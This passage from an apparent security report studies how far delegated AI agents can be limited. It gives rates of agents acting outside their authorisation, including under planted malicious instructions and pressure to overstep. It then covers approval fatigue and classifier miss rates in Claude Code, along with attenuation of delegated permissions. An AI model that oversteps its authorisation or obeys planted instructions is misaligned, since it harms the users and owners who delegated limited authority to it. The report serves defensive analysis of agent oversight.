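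Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action about as often, at 19.1%.

| Comparison | Share of runs outside authorisation |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm, or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% |
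| Planted malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Of the three differences, only the third is statistically significant. It matters for the choice of limits because CaMeL and the Rule of Two defend mainly against planted instructions, and a privileged model that has never processed untrusted text may still write a program that does more than the user wanted.

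The fourth difference suggests that agents should ask more often. It held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The user was also simulated. It always answered and refused every proposal outside the authorisation, which real users won't always do.

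Three disagreements in 100 runs are too few to explain a rate near one in five. But that rate shouldn't be read as the risk in everyday use, because the tasks came from cases where agents had overstepped, and Zhang and colleagues built in pressure to overstep. They read it that way when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. However, the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list and would have missed any others. Runs were also limited to five minutes, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

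### Human approval

Approval requirements make an agent ask before it acts, at least for its most important actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks need stricter limits than reversible ones. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, deleting a database or making a trade is not. A company could let its assistant draft emails freely but require approval before it sends each one.

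The approver has to understand what the action will cause. A manager who saw a request to write summary.txt to the shared folder would probably approve it, and the leak would still happen. Approval helps most when the danger is visible in the request.

People often miss even visible dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default on most plans.

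Anthropic makes the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a company's engineers. The fall from 17% to 5% is still good evidence of fatigue. Reserving approval for rare, irreversible acts should reduce it, but that might not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

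Whole plans may be easier to judge than single requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single requests. Many probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. CaMeL already writes its plan as a program before it acts, so an owner could have someone approve that program once instead of approving every step.

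A classifier that replaces human approval can let dangerous commands through. Even after Anthropic improved it, the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study and wants more independent evidence on planted instructions.

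### Whether attenuation is enough

Some engineers argue that attenuation already contains a compromised agent, which would make these limits less important. Tallam describes even a compromised agent's authority as "bounded by construction" under attenuation. A planted instruction, however persuasive, fails if it needs a permission that the agent's delegation chain lacks. This would stop the invoice attack described earlier, because the user had allowed only reading and a finance agent at the end of that chain could not pay anyone.

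Tallam also claims that attenuation rules out confused deputies. This is true of a deputy that acts under the requester's chain, but the nightly copying program is outside the delegate's chain and still publishes the records.

The opposing view is that checking permission for single acts is the wrong approach when agents make plans. OpenAI partly supports this view in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions are authorised. Tallam makes the case more fully, despite the claim about bounds, arguing that ordinary authorisation software decides each request separately and so can't detect that a series of permitted acts amounts to a theft. Tallam's architecture therefore adds checks on the agent's plan and the session's history. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees informally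 and has not yet tested the full system on live agents.

The two views are compatible. Attenuation is worth having because it firmly limits which permissions a compromised delegate can use, however that delegate behaves. The damage those permissions can do depends on the combinations, deputies and listeners that the other limits address. If an owner checked only plans and didn't attenuate permissions, one bad plan that got through could do far more damage, because the delegate would have all its parent's permissions.

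Some owners go further than attenuation and forbid delegates to delegate at all, or limit how many times a permission can be passed on. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that this makes systems less secure. Suppose someone can query and update a database but can't delegate those permissions, because they received them at the last step the limit allows. They want to run a query with a program they only partly trust. Since they can't give it a token that permits only queries, they give it their own credential. The program can then update the database in their name, and the logs no longer show who did what.

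In the notation of the subset argument, the ban changes D ⊂ P to D = P. The same objection applies to Niyikiza's tokens, because the last agent a depth limit allows can't pass on a narrower token.

Karp bases the argument on years of consulting and gives no figures, but in Anthropic's data, people get around a different restriction in a similar way. Nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad.

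Karp would replace the ban on delegation with a request not to delegate, and have people who ignore it record their reasons. That suits employees, who mostly want to comply, but a compromised agent could ignore the request and invent a reason. For agents, it would be safer to permit delegation only when the new token is narrower, and to keep budgets and histories in one place for the whole task. A ban is meant to keep long chains of delegation under control, but a shared history covers every delegate, however long the chain.
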